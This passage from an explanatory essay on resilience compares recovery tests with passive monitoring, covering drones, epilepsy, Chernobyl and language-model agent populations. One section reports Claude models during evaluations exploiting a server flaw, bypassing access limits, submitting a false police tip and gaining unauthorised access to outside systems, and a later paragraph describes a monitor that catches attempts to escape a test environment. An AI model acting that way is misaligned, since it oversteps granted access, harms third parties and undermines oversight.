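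Some evidence, however, links slow recovery to longer survival. C-reactive protein rises in the blood during inflammation and falls as it subsides. Among older hospital patients, those whose levels fell more slowly tended to live longer (Barma, Goodbrand and colleagues, 2016, *Slower Decline in C-Reactive Protein after an Inflammatory Insult Is Associated with Longer Survival*).

A passive indicator such as variance can also mean opposite things in different variables. Radboudumc's *Towards the real time monitoring of patient resilience* describes a study of 121 older hospital patients who wore sensors. Those with more variable activity were less frail. The body needs to keep blood pressure stable but lets heart rate change with demand, so greater variance can be a bad sign in blood pressure and a good sign in heart rate.

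Where slow recovery predicts death, a tipping point is only one possible explanation. Recovery can slow when no tipping point is ahead, and gradual wear of the heart, lungs and muscles could both slow recovery and raise the risk of death. Poor general health explains the link between heart-rate recovery and cancer more easily than an approaching tipping point in the heart does. *Heart Rate Recovery (HRR) Is Not a Singular Predictor for Physical Fitness* cites a study of 491 twins and siblings in which heart-rate recovery was partly genetic, so two people with different rates may be equally healthy.

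### Extrapolating to the end of life

Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*, used the theory to try to estimate the age at which human recovery would stop. They combined routine blood counts into one score, weighting each measurement by how well it predicted death. They then followed the score in 407 people aged 40 to 90 who didn't appear frail and who each had 10 to 20 blood tests over up to three and a half years.

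Pyrkov and colleagues inferred recovery time from autocorrelation, without giving participants a challenge, and found that it rose from about two weeks at age 40 to over eight weeks at 90. The recovery rate fell roughly linearly with age and, when extrapolated, reached zero between 110 and 170 years. A similar extrapolation for variance gave 120 to 150 years, which they interpret as an absolute limit on human lifespan.

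The limit depends heavily on the type of tipping point. Recovery times of two and eight weeks correspond to recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.125 per week. A straight line through these two rounded rates reaches zero at age 107. If the threshold is a fold and age moves the body steadily towards it, the squared rates should fall along a straight line instead, which reaches zero at 93. Many people live past 93, and the oldest person on record reached 122. So either ageing doesn't fit this simple fold model, or autocorrelation doesn't measure the recovery rate well here.

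There is good reason to doubt that the autocorrelation measures recovery rate. If older people have longer infections, their successive blood tests will be more alike, even if their bodies return to normal just as fast once the infection ends. The 40-year-olds and 90-year-olds were also different people, born half a century apart. Pyrkov and colleagues found the same trend in step counts from phones, and their later analysis of Fitbit data, *Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data*, found it again. The trend is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the blood score, but older people's step counts could also be more alike from week to week because their routines are more regular. The slowing between 40 and 90 is much better supported than the lifespan limit, which lies decades beyond nearly all the data.

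### Small tests before a large shock

Studying patients before and after planned surgery is a more direct way to check whether recovery from a small shock predicts recovery from a large one. Every patient faces a major stressor on a known date, so researchers can run the small test beforehand.

The results so far are modest. *Clinical covariates that improve surgical risk prediction and guide targeted prehabilitation* reports that heart-rate recovery before major abdominal cancer surgery modestly predicted death in the following years. Klop and colleagues gave the standing test to 113 patients before heart or aortic surgery. Each 10 mmHg reduction in blood pressure 50 to 60 seconds after standing was associated with a hospital stay about 12% longer. After adjustment for frailty and other illnesses, the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant, so the test may mostly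 have detected what doctors could already learn from a patient's records. It didn't predict complications, and it didn't predict length of stay in a second group of 143 older patients who had more varied operations.

Klop and colleagues also asked patients to squeeze a rubber bulb as hard as they could until their grip fell to half its maximum strength. In the older group, patients who held on longer left hospital sooner, as expected, but in the heart and aortic group they stayed longer. This may be because many of the patients in the heart and aortic group had an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, and doctors had told them to avoid strain. Some may have let go early for fear of rupturing it.

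The choice of who had surgery may have hidden some of the test's value. Of the 249 older patients whose decision was known, 101 didn't have surgery. If doctors turned away those least likely to recover, the study lacked the outcomes that would have tested the prediction best. Surgery also typically took place about ten weeks after the test, long enough for a patient's condition to change.

Walston's Study of Physical Resilience and Aging (SPRING) gives participants several challenge tests before one of three stressors: knee replacement, the start of dialysis or bone marrow transplant. *The Measurement of Physical Resiliencies* (Bandeen-Roche, Varadhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot with 77 older adults and a larger study with about 100 for each stressor. In the pilot, recovery varied considerably even among people who had faced the same stressor. This gives the researchers differences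 in recovery to predict, and using three stressors lets them check whether the same test results predict recovery from all of them.

A design like this can show whether people who recover slowly from a small shock also cope worse with a large one. To show that a person is approaching a tipping point, researchers would have to repeat the same challenge in that person as their health changed, and find that recovery slowed before an abrupt decline.

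## Statistical comparison of active tests and passive monitoring

In the surgery studies, researchers gave patients a small disturbance and timed their recovery from it. In the blood-count study, researchers inferred recovery time from autocorrelation without disturbing anyone. A calculation shows how much data each approach needs to estimate the recovery rate λ equally well. It assumes that the system is linear, that background shocks are independent from one moment to the next (white noise), and that the experimenter knows the equilibrium and continuously measures the deviation from it.

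### How much one shock is worth

The calculation starts from the equation for a system with random shocks, dx = −λx dt + σ dW. In a short time dt, recovery moves the system by −λx dt, and noise adds a random step with variance σ² dt. Dividing the observed step by −x dt gives an estimate of λ with a squared error of

σ² dt/(x dt)² = σ²/(x² dt)

on average. The error is small when x is large, because the pull back towards equilibrium then stands out from the noise. Statisticians call the reciprocal of the squared error *information*. The noise at different moments is independent, so the information adds up over time:

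information about λ = (1/σ²) ∫ x² dt

In an undisturbed system, x² averages V = σ²/(2λ), so a record of length T contains T/(2λ) of Fisher information about the recovery rate λ. The relative standard error in λ is then √(2/N), where N = λT is the number of return times in the record.

A shock of k standard deviations moves the system to x = k√V, where V is the variance of its ordinary fluctuations, and x then decays as e^(−λt). The integral of x² over the recovery is k²V/(2λ), which gives k²/(4λ²) of Fisher information about the recovery rate λ, or a relative standard error of 2/k. Passive monitoring gives the same amount of information when the record is N = k²/2 recovery times long, where one recovery time is 1/λ.

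| Shock (standard deviations) | Equivalent watching time (return times) | Error from one shock | Shocks needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 67% | 45 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 40% | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 4 |

Passive monitoring takes 200 return times to estimate the recovery rate with a 10% error. Sixteen shocks of 5 standard deviations, spaced three return times apart, achieve the same error in 48 return times. This spacing is long enough because 86% of the information from a shock arrives within one return time and almost all of it within three.

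Suppose the number of water fleas in the tank normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20. Removing 100 of them is then a shock of 5 standard deviations. With a return time of five days, sixteen tests take 240 days, while passive monitoring takes 1,000 days.

The advantage of active testing shrinks as the tipping point approaches. After the ration cut, the return time is twenty days and the same background shocks produce a standard deviation of 40 fleas. Removing 80 fleas is then a shock of 2 standard deviations, which gives as much information as two return times of passive monitoring. A bigger shock would give more information, but the shrinking basin of attraction limits how big a shock is safe.

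Infrequent measurement reduces the precision of passive monitoring more than that of active tests. If the experimenter measures only once per return time, estimating λ from autocorrelation with a 10% error takes about 640 return times instead of 200. The error in an estimate of λ from one shock of 5 standard deviations rises only from 40% to 47%.

### When the noise changes

Besides their precision, active tests can separate the recovery from background noise, however strong or correlated over time that noise is. If an experimenter repeats a small shock many times and averages the recoveries, the background fluctuations cancel and leave x₀e^(−λt). This holds as long as the shocks don't coincide with something else that moves the system, such as a weekly feeding.

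In passive data, a change in the noise can look like slower recovery. Suppose the tank's background shocks, previously independent, start to follow weather whose correlation fades with a time constant of two days. The correlation between successive daily counts rises from 0.82 to 0.96. An observer who assumed white noise would conclude that λ had dropped from 0.2 to 0.04 per day, although it hadn't changed. Weaker noise can also hide slower recovery, because the variance σ²/2λ stays the same if λ and σ² both halve. Van de Leemput and colleagues therefore consider direct measurement of recovery the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down.

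Better statistics can remove some false alarms. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that strengthening noise can make variance rise in an almost perfectly straight line with no tipping point ahead. Near a real tipping point, the variance should rise more and more steeply. Masuda's method raises an alarm only if such a curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three successive values of the driver.

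In all 100 simulated approaches to a fold, the method gave a warning in time, but it located the threshold less well. In one run, it gave the warning at a driver value of 2.70 and estimated the fold at 3.19 instead of 3.08, which overstates the remaining margin by 28%. The simulations supplied 100 measurements at each of up to 50 driver values, more than most field studies have. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate could presumably still make the method give wrong results.

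Active tests can also help show whether the coming change is gradual or abrupt. Sanders and colleagues tried to determine this from undisturbed fluctuations by fitting a cubic term as well as a linear one. The method worked better with longer records, stronger noise and a closer threshold, but these conditions also make the system more likely to tip by chance first. A deliberate shock produces a large deviation without waiting for noise to cause one. In the pitchfork equations dx/dt = −x + x³ (abrupt) and dx/dt = −x − x³ (gradual), very small shocks decay at a rate of 1, but a shock of 0.5 initially decays at a rate of 0.75 in the abrupt case and 1.25 in the gradual one.

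Passive monitoring has practical advantages that this comparison leaves out. It doesn't interfere with the system, and it can detect a change that happens between two tests. It also works on old records, such as satellite images of a forest that has since burned down, where an active test is no longer possible.

### Both methods on the same system

The two approaches agreed in the cyanobacteria but not always in the tidal marshes. Epilepsy research allows a closer comparison, because researchers can stimulate a brain and record its undisturbed activity through the same implanted electrodes. Here the driver is the excitability of neurons, and the collapse is a seizure. Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues (2024), in *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures*, studied 17 mice without epilepsy and 10 patients with it. In the mice, they lowered excitability with one drug and raised it with another.

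They then trained a classifier to distinguish low, normal and high excitability. It used either the quarter-second response to a single pulse of light, which activated genetically modified neurons, or four seconds of undisturbed recording. In the eight mice that had received both drugs, the classifier performed better with the pulse responses, which took a sixteenth of the recording time.

Lepeu and colleagues also measured ecological resilience directly, by counting how many rapid pulses it took to start a seizure. Mice that responded more strongly to a single pulse had seizures after fewer pulses, which is rare evidence that a small shock can predict the effect of a large one. It isn't quite evidence about λ, because they measured the response by the length of the line that the brain signal traced after each pulse, and that length depends on how strongly the brain reacts as well as on how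 fast the reaction fades.

Drugs controlled the excitability in those mice. *Perturbation‐induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats* describes a test on naturally occurring seizures. Researchers gave the rats the same electrical stimuli for several weeks, and recordings of the responses forecast seizures better than recordings made without stimulation.

A stimulus may reveal slowing only in the part of the system it reaches. *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states* reports a simulation of two connected groups of neurons. As a seizure approached, variance and autocorrelation rose in the responses to stimulation, but generally not in undisturbed activity. The rise appeared only in the stimulated group.

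Pirani and Jafarpour (2022), in *Network Critical Slowing Down*, compare active tests and passive monitoring in simulated networks. In one network, oscillators pull one another into a common rhythm, as generators in a power grid do. They fall out of step at a fold, when the load on one link reaches the link's maximum. Pirani and Jafarpour pushed one of five oscillators for a second and measured the remaining deviation two seconds later. The deviation was 14 times as large in a network near the fold as in one far from it.

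The pattern of the deviation also showed which link was failing. Differences across a weak link take longest to even out, so the remaining deviation was positive on one side of the link and negative on the other. An operator using this method needs precise measurements from every node, a map of the network and a threshold chosen in advance.

In the passive version, each node monitors its own variance and can raise an alarm without information from the others. Nobody has to disturb the network, but the alarm doesn't show which link is failing. Pirani and Jafarpour don't compare how much data the two methods need. They also assume the noise strength is known, which avoids the main weakness of passive monitoring.

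### Drones and other controlled machines

Machines are well suited to testing passive monitoring because their sensors take hundreds of measurements a second. In 2026, Jasper van Beers and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published three studies, mostly on quadrotors, which are small drones with four propellers. A program called a controller keeps the drone stable by constantly correcting the speed of each propeller. If the corrections come too late or respond to false readings, they can amplify the drone's movements until it crashes or shoots upwards.

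Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, damaged a drone by cutting pieces off one propeller at a time. The drone always lost control at about 30% damage, and sometimes at 15% in demanding flight. They recorded propeller speeds in 247 flights at 0, 10 and 15% damage. Autocorrelation rose with damage, and more so when the damage was to the rear propellers, probably because the battery sits at the back and puts more load on them.

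The rise in autocorrelation is clearer across many flights than in any single one. A recording from a drone with 10% damage had a higher median autocorrelation than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. At 15% damage, this rose to 76%. Wind from a large fan also raised autocorrelation, which made 10% damage hard to distinguish from wind, but 15% damage could still be distinguished.

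A damaged blade also vibrates and adds noise to the sensor readings, so some of the rise may come from changed noise instead of slower recovery. Tilting the drone briefly and timing its return to level would help separate the two. The researchers acknowledge that their indicator doesn't show how close the drone is to the threshold and that it requires a healthy drone for comparison. If the healthy drone is already close to instability, it may lose control before the indicator changes much.

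Passive monitoring can also miss a problem when the machine isn't working hard. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the thrust of one of a drone's propellers by 14.5%. Autocorrelation looked the same as in a healthy drone during five hovering flights, but was higher when the drone flew figures of eight. At a thrust loss of 21.5%, autocorrelation was visibly higher even when the drone hovered, and three of five figure-eight flights ended in a crash.

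The same study simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and varied the difficulty by multiplying the strength of gravity. As gravity rose from half to twice its normal strength, the average error in the pole's angle hardly changed, while the median autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.79. At three times normal gravity, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs. An operator who tracked only the average error would have noticed the problem later than one who also tracked autocorrelation.

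The third study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), uses autocorrelation to predict loss of control. The program compares recent autocorrelation values, over several windows of different lengths, with those from normal flight and with the values near 1 that theory predicts at a tipping point. The shortest window typically produces the first detection, and the program uses the order and timing of the detections to estimate when control will fail, at most 0.9 seconds ahead.

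Across four drones, the method detected 90 of 91 losses of control and gave false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights. In a comparison on one drone, neural networks trained on the same kind of data gave many more premature alarms. Half a second of warning is useful to a controller that updates thousands of times a second, but not to a human pilot.

All three studies depended on choices about how to process the data. The researchers first subtract a moving average to remove slow, deliberate manoeuvres, and then calculate autocorrelation over a second window. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues offer two rules for this. If the sensor takes F readings a second and instability is likely to appear at frequencies above f, the moving average should cover at most F/4f readings, and the autocorrelation window should be at least eight times as long. With 500 readings a second and f of about 20 per second, this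 gives 6 and 48 readings. The settings still varied widely:

| Experiment | Moving average (milliseconds) | Autocorrelation window (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 6 | 600 |
| Hovering and figure-eight flights | 12 | 96 |
| Forecasts, 56-gram drone | 20 | 100 |
| Forecasts, 265-gram drone | 50 | 100 |
| Forecasts, 510-gram drone | 16 | 50 |

The trend in the propeller study remained after changes to both windows, so the result doesn't depend on one setting. But for the 510-gram drone, the researchers had to choose new windows because its controller filtered the sensor data differently. Someone monitoring a new kind of machine would have to make similar choices, perhaps without ever having seen it fail. Subtracting such a short moving average also removes much of the slower movement, so the formula ρ = e^(−λΔt) can't be used to convert the remaining autocorrelation into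 λ.

### Watching continuously and testing after an alarm

An operator can combine the two approaches by monitoring all the time and running a recovery test only when the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a system has lost resilience in 20 of 1,000 periods, and the monitor detects 90% of these and gives false alarms in 16% of healthy periods, about the rate in the drone forecasts. It then raises 18 true alarms and 157 false ones, so the operator runs tests in 175 periods instead of 1,000. If the tests confirm 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 16 true and 8 false alarms remain.

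Active tests don't have to be very precise to help correct a passive monitor. Four shocks of 5 standard deviations give an error of 20%, which is enough to distinguish a recovery rate λ that has halved from one that hasn't changed. The gain from combining the two methods depends on their having different sources of error. A change in the noise mostly causes errors in the monitor, so a test can correct them. A cold spell that slows every process in the system would cause errors in both.

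The two measurements are also more informative together. A recovery test gives λ, and the variance V then gives the strength of the background shocks through σ² = 2λV. An operator needs both λ and σ² to estimate the risk that a series of random shocks will tip the system. In a network like Pirani and Jafarpour's, monitoring the variance at each node could detect a problem, and a deliberate pulse could then locate the failing link.

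An operator who tests only after an alarm can miss a loss of resilience that the indicators don't detect. In the yeast, the indicators barely changed until long after the population had become unable to survive a salt shock, and the drone with 14.5% less thrust looked healthy while hovering. Some tests therefore need to run on a fixed schedule, including under demanding conditions, whatever the indicators show.

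## When the test itself causes the collapse

A recovery test can push a system past the tipping point that the experimenter wanted to locate. The shock has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations, but as the system nears the tipping point, those fluctuations grow and the largest shock it can survive shrinks. Van de Leemput and colleagues describe this dilemma for ecosystems.

### How small a safe shock becomes

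In the simplest fold equation, dx/dt = μ − x², the distance to the basin edge equals the recovery rate λ, which makes the dilemma easy to put into numbers. Suppose an experimenter never uses a shock larger than 30% of that distance. Ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of σ/√(2λ), where σ is the strength of the background noise, so the shock amounts to

k = 0.3λ√(2λ)/σ

standard deviations. One shock gives λ with a relative error of 2/k, so getting the error down to 10% takes 400/k² shocks. With σ = 0.05 and three return times for each test, the figures are:

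| λ | Largest allowed shock | Shock in standard deviations | Tests for a 10% error | Time for all tests | Average time until noise tips the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 6 | 18 | practically never |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 45 | 270 | over 200 million |
| 0.35 | 0.105 | 1.8 | 130 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 1.1 | 356 | 4,300 | 200 |

The last column comes from the standard weak-noise approximation, (2π/λ)e^(λ³/(3σ²)). Halving λ requires eight times as many tests, and each test takes twice as long.

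At λ = 0.25, noise alone would tip the system during about the seventeenth of the 356 tests, on average. Even a estimate with a 50% error would require 15 tests, which take almost as long as the system is expected to last. Passive monitoring needs 200 return times for a 10% error, or 800 time units here. So by this stage neither method can measure λ precisely before the system is likely to collapse.

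The shocks stop being worthwhile somewhat earlier. Below λ ≈ 0.44, a 30% shock adds less information than the ordinary fluctuations do over the same three return times. An experimenter who stops the shocks there and keeps monitoring loses less than half the information, but also loses the protection the shocks gave against changes in the noise.

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows the distance to the edge, which is usually what the test is meant to measure. Near a fold, that distance is proportional to λ, so reducing the shock in proportion to the last measured λ keeps it at the same fraction of the distance, even if that fraction is unknown. Keeping the shock the same size is dangerous, because a shock of 0.3 that covers 30% of the distance at λ = 1 triggers the collapse once λ has dropped to 0.3.

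The distance also depends on which variable the experimenter disturbs. The *smallest fatal shock* is the weakest disturbance, in any direction, that takes a system out of its basin. In the earlier example of one-sided interaction, x decays at a rate of 1, y decays at a rate of 2 and pushes x upwards with a strength of 10, and the basin ends at x = 4. A shock to x alone is fatal at 4, but a shock to y alone is fatal at 1.6, because x later rises to 2.5 times the size of the shock. The worst mixture of the two is fatal at 1.57. An experimenter who had studied only x might set a limit of 1.2, which is 30% of the distance in x but 75% of a fatal shock to y. Finding the smallest fatal shock requires a model of the system and a search through the possible directions, which gets harder as the number of variables grows.

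### Shocks that add up

A series of harmless shocks can be fatal if each one arrives before the system has recovered from the last. If every shock moves the system by A and the interval between shocks is T, then Ae^(−λT) is left of the previous shock when a new one arrives, Ae^(−2λT) of the one before that, and so on. Just after each shock, the total deviation approaches

A/(1 − e^(−λT))

With an interval of three return times, this is only 5% more than a single shock. But an experimenter who tests every Monday keeps T constant, so the interval covers fewer return times as λ falls.

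The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the pull back towards equilibrium keeps growing in proportion to the deviation. In the fold equation the pull weakens near the edge. If a is the deviation towards the edge, the quantity a/(λ − a) shrinks by a factor of e^(−λT) between shocks. Working out when the deviation can settle into a repeating pattern gives the largest shock that the system can survive indefinitely:

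A_max = λ tanh(λT/4)

For very long intervals, A_max equals λ, the whole distance to the edge. With shocks of 0.1 every 3 time units, the schedule looks very safe at λ = 1, where A_max is 0.64, but it causes collapse once λ falls to about 0.37. At that point a single shock would move the system only 27% of the way to the edge, and the simpler formula would predict no collapse until λ ≈ 0.21.

Kelly, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery-induced tipping in Stommel's kicked ocean box model*, found the same danger, and a stranger one, in a well-known model of Atlantic circulation. The model has two connected boxes of seawater, one at low latitude and one at high latitude. In one stable state, the temperature difference drives the circulation, as in today's Atlantic. In the other, the salinity difference drives it the opposite way. The researchers simulated bursts of fresh water as sudden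 kicks to the salinity difference. A single kick must exceed about 0.15 to push the model out of the first state's basin of attraction, and they used repeated kicks of 0.1.

The circulation almost recovered between kicks spaced 9 time units apart, but it tipped into the other basin when the spacing was less than 4.9, although no single kick was large enough to tip it from equilibrium. The recovery rate calculated from the model's equations is about 0.76, so 4.9 time units is 3.7 return times. The simple formula predicts a build-up of just 2% at that spacing. The fold formula is closer, giving a critical interval of about 4.2, but still slightly underestimates the spacing needed. Waiting three return times is therefore not a safe rule when each shock covers two-thirds of the distance to the basin boundary.

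More surprisingly, kicks less than 0.23 apart left the system in its original basin. Such frequent kicks act almost like a steady inflow of fresh water, reversing the circulation but holding it where it would return to normal if they stopped. Lengthening the interval from 0.1 to 1 let the system drift across the basin boundary, so it would no longer recover. Kelly and colleagues call this *recovery-induced tipping* and found it for kicks of up to about 0.6. These intervals are far shorter than those between real seasonal or decadal pulses of fresh water, so the result isn't a forecast for the Atlantic. But it shows that a longer pause between shocks is not necessarily safer unless it lets the system recover almost completely.

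### The test at Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could briefly keep powering the cooling pumps after its steam supply was cut. According to the trade magazine NEI, the plan was to reduce the reactor to about 30% of full power, isolate the emergency cooling so it wouldn't start by mistake, and then shut off the turbine. Staff had run the test the year before, but the turbine's voltage dropped too fast, so this time they were trying new voltage regulators.

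An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated the accident and revised its findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992). The test procedure called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. While the operators were reducing power, it plunged to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. They could raise it only to 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test at that level.

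In a reactor of this type, turning more of the cooling water into steam raises the power, which produces more steam. Other effects normally outweigh this feedback, and a small rise in power dies away. At 200 megawatts, with almost all the control rods withdrawn, they did not outweigh it, and a small deviation would have grown without intervention. The reactor was therefore already unstable when the test began.

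Shutting off the turbine slowed four of the eight pumps, which reduced water flow and produced more steam. The emergency shutdown then probably made things much worse. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite displaced water in the lower part of the core and raised the power there. Engineers had found this defect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The group says it isn't certain what started the surge in power.

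In 1986 the group had accepted the Soviet view that the operators were almost entirely to blame. By 1992 it put much more weight on the reactor's design and on weak regulation, and it found that several supposed violations had not broken any rule. It still criticised the operators severely for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. It thought they should have stopped until someone had properly evaluated the change.

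The Chernobyl staff applied a planned shock to the reactor, though not to measure its recovery. Conditions were very different from those in the plan, and the previous year's test couldn't show that the shock was safe under them. The staff also lacked an up-to-date measure of the safety margin. The computer that calculated how much control the rods had left was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, and became unreliable around the time of the test.

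### AI tests that reached real websites

A test can also harm systems other than the one being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's AI model, Claude, took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. It also used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

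In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that on 18 July the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, we cannot estimate how often a similar test would go wrong. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

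Some of the tests in these cases had internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents in which the experimenters believed there was no internet access. They told Claude this and said it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One incident happened in January 2026 but was found only in August, because the first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

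These evaluations are relevant because an operator who plans to wreck a copy of an agent population relies on that copy being isolated. The shock itself could also provoke this kind of behaviour. Blocking a tool for an hour is an obvious pulse to try on a group of agents, and Claude responded to some restrictions by finding a way around them. However, none of the evaluations was a recovery test either, since nobody applied a measured shock or timed a recovery, and no system collapsed.

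### Making a test safer

An experimenter who knows little about the basin can start with a shock barely larger than the background noise and repeat it. Four shocks give as much information as one shock twice as large. If the experimenter knows which direction the edge is in, pushing the system away from it is safer still. In the grazing model, this means adding vegetation instead of removing it.

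Comparing two small shocks towards the edge can even give an estimate of how far away the edge is. In the fold equation, a shock that uses a share u of the distance takes

1 + ln((1 − 0.37u)/(1 − u))

return times to shrink to 37% of its size, instead of exactly one. In the pasture at a grazing pressure of 2.5, the earlier tests with 5% and 10% losses gave recovery rates of 0.175 and 0.157, or 0.193 when extrapolated to a very small shock. By the formula, the 10% shock used about 29% of the distance, so the pasture should survive a loss of up to about 35%. The true figure is 37%. But the estimate depends on a small difference between two rates. If the second rate were 5% too low or too high, the answer would be 25% or 59%.

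Confining the shock to a small area limits the damage only while the surroundings can repair it. A large enough clearing can make the whole pasture collapse even before the fold. In van de Leemput and colleagues' simulations, recovery from clearings of a fixed size always slowed before that point, so a series of such tests would have given a warning. A single test in progress is harder to judge. Close to the threshold, total vegetation can keep falling for a while after the clearing and still recover, so a growing shortfall doesn't prove that the test has caused a collapse.

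Testing copies in parallel solves the problem of time. At λ = 0.25 in the fold equation, 356 tests in a row take 4,300 time units, but testing 356 copies once each in parallel takes 12. Noise alone would tip about 20 of the copies in that time, and the shocks would tip some more, but most would survive long enough to provide a measurement, and the original would never receive a shock. However, the copies have to be properly isolated, and someone has to check that they are.

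A rule for stopping when recovery is late is unreliable if it uses only one test. In the tank of water fleas, removing 100 animals should leave a shortfall of 25 after a week if λ is still 0.2 per day, and 50 if it has halved. An experimenter could stop the series whenever the shortfall is above 37. If the healthy population ordinarily fluctuates by 20 fleas, this rule would give a false alarm in 26% of healthy tests and miss 30% of those in which λ had halved. Averaging four tests lowers these figures to 10% and 15%. It may be reasonable to set the limit lower and accept more false alarms, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a collapse.

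Some limits are simple enough to enforce automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a program stops a test that exceeds its limits, but it wouldn't detect that a population within those limits was recovering too slowly.

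The experimenter also needs a way to undo the shock. In the tank, they could keep the 100 removed fleas alive and put them back if the population doesn't recover. They need to test this procedure while the system is still far from the threshold, because an emergency measure can push the system in the wrong direction, as inserting the control rods at Chernobyl probably did.

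## Perturbation experiments on populations of language-model agents

Researchers have disturbed groups of language-model agents by taking away their resources, replacing members and interrupting their conversations. In other experiments, they have changed a driver step by step until a group switched abruptly to another state. But as of December 2026, no published study seems to have combined the two approaches by giving a group the same small shock at several levels of a driver and fitting a recovery rate each time. Existing experiments show whether groups recover, but rarely whether recovery slows before a collapse.

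### Shared resources

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game where players pick apples from six trees. How fast apples grow back depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears permanently. A program that picked apples without restraint took part in every game. In nine scenarios, the researchers also removed apples one, two or three times, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed.

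Human groups scored higher on resilience than the agents did, and their scores stayed high as the shocks got worse. Agents that couldn't communicate did much worse as the shocks increased. Agents that exchanged messages did better, except when the shocks were both frequent and large.

For each of four measures, such as the number of apples, the resilience score is in effect the average ratio of the group's performance to a baseline, not a recovery rate. A drop to 50% for 20 steps therefore lowers the score as much as a drop to 75% for 40 steps. All groups also shared one baseline, so a group that overharvests even when undisturbed gets a low score. The agents did overharvest, and typically used up all the apples within 250 steps, so their low scores may have little to do with slow recovery. Every group also played the scenarios in order of severity, which mixes the effect of larger shocks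 with that of experience. The researchers varied the shocks but did not vary any driver.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the theory of tipping points. It simulates communities of GPT-4o agents that work in three factories. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and dies if it runs out. Agents can give resources away, attack one another or use resources to create a new agent. The state variable is the number of agents. Prompts strengthen or suppress the agents' values, such as benevolence.

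In one test they suppressed a value in about half of the residents and started communities with 3 to 33 members, much as Dai and colleagues started yeast cultures at many densities. From the daily changes in population they estimated a stable size and a lower, critical size, below which a community tends to die out. They also calculated lag-1 autocorrelation in the communities that didn't collapse. The last column of this table converts it to a return time with the formula ρ = e^(−λΔt):

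| Suppressed value | Distance to basin edge (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied return time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |

The four conditions rank in the same order on both measures, as the theory predicts. Communities also approached their stable size more slowly when the researchers suppressed benevolence or power. But both measures come from the same set of runs, so neither independently confirms the other.

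The runs are too short and too few to support most of these differences. Simulations lasted 50 or 100 days, which is less than the implied return time without benevolence, and most of the paper's tests used three runs per setting. If there were three 100-day runs at each of six starting sizes, the 1,800 days would contain about 27 return times for the unmodified communities, which would give λ with an error of 27%. The difference in λ between these communities and those without benevolence would then be only 1.6 standard errors. The difference would be less than one standard error for power and about 3.5 for tradition. Each condition has 5,320 pairs of successive days, but these came from resampling the data, which adds no information about λ.

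Pooling runs can also create autocorrelation even when recovery is fast. If half of the communities fluctuate around 20 residents and half around 30, with independent daily noise of standard deviation 1, deviations from the common average of 25 have an autocorrelation of 0.96, even though each community would recover from a shock within a day. Removing a few residents from a settled community and timing its recovery would avoid this problem.

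In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied a driver, the share of residents with a given value prompt, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, with three runs at each level. The average population sometimes changed sharply from one step to the next, and patterns were similar with a second language model. Five levels are too few to distinguish a tipping point from a steep but gradual change, and the researchers applied no shocks at any of them.

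### When the group returns to a bad state

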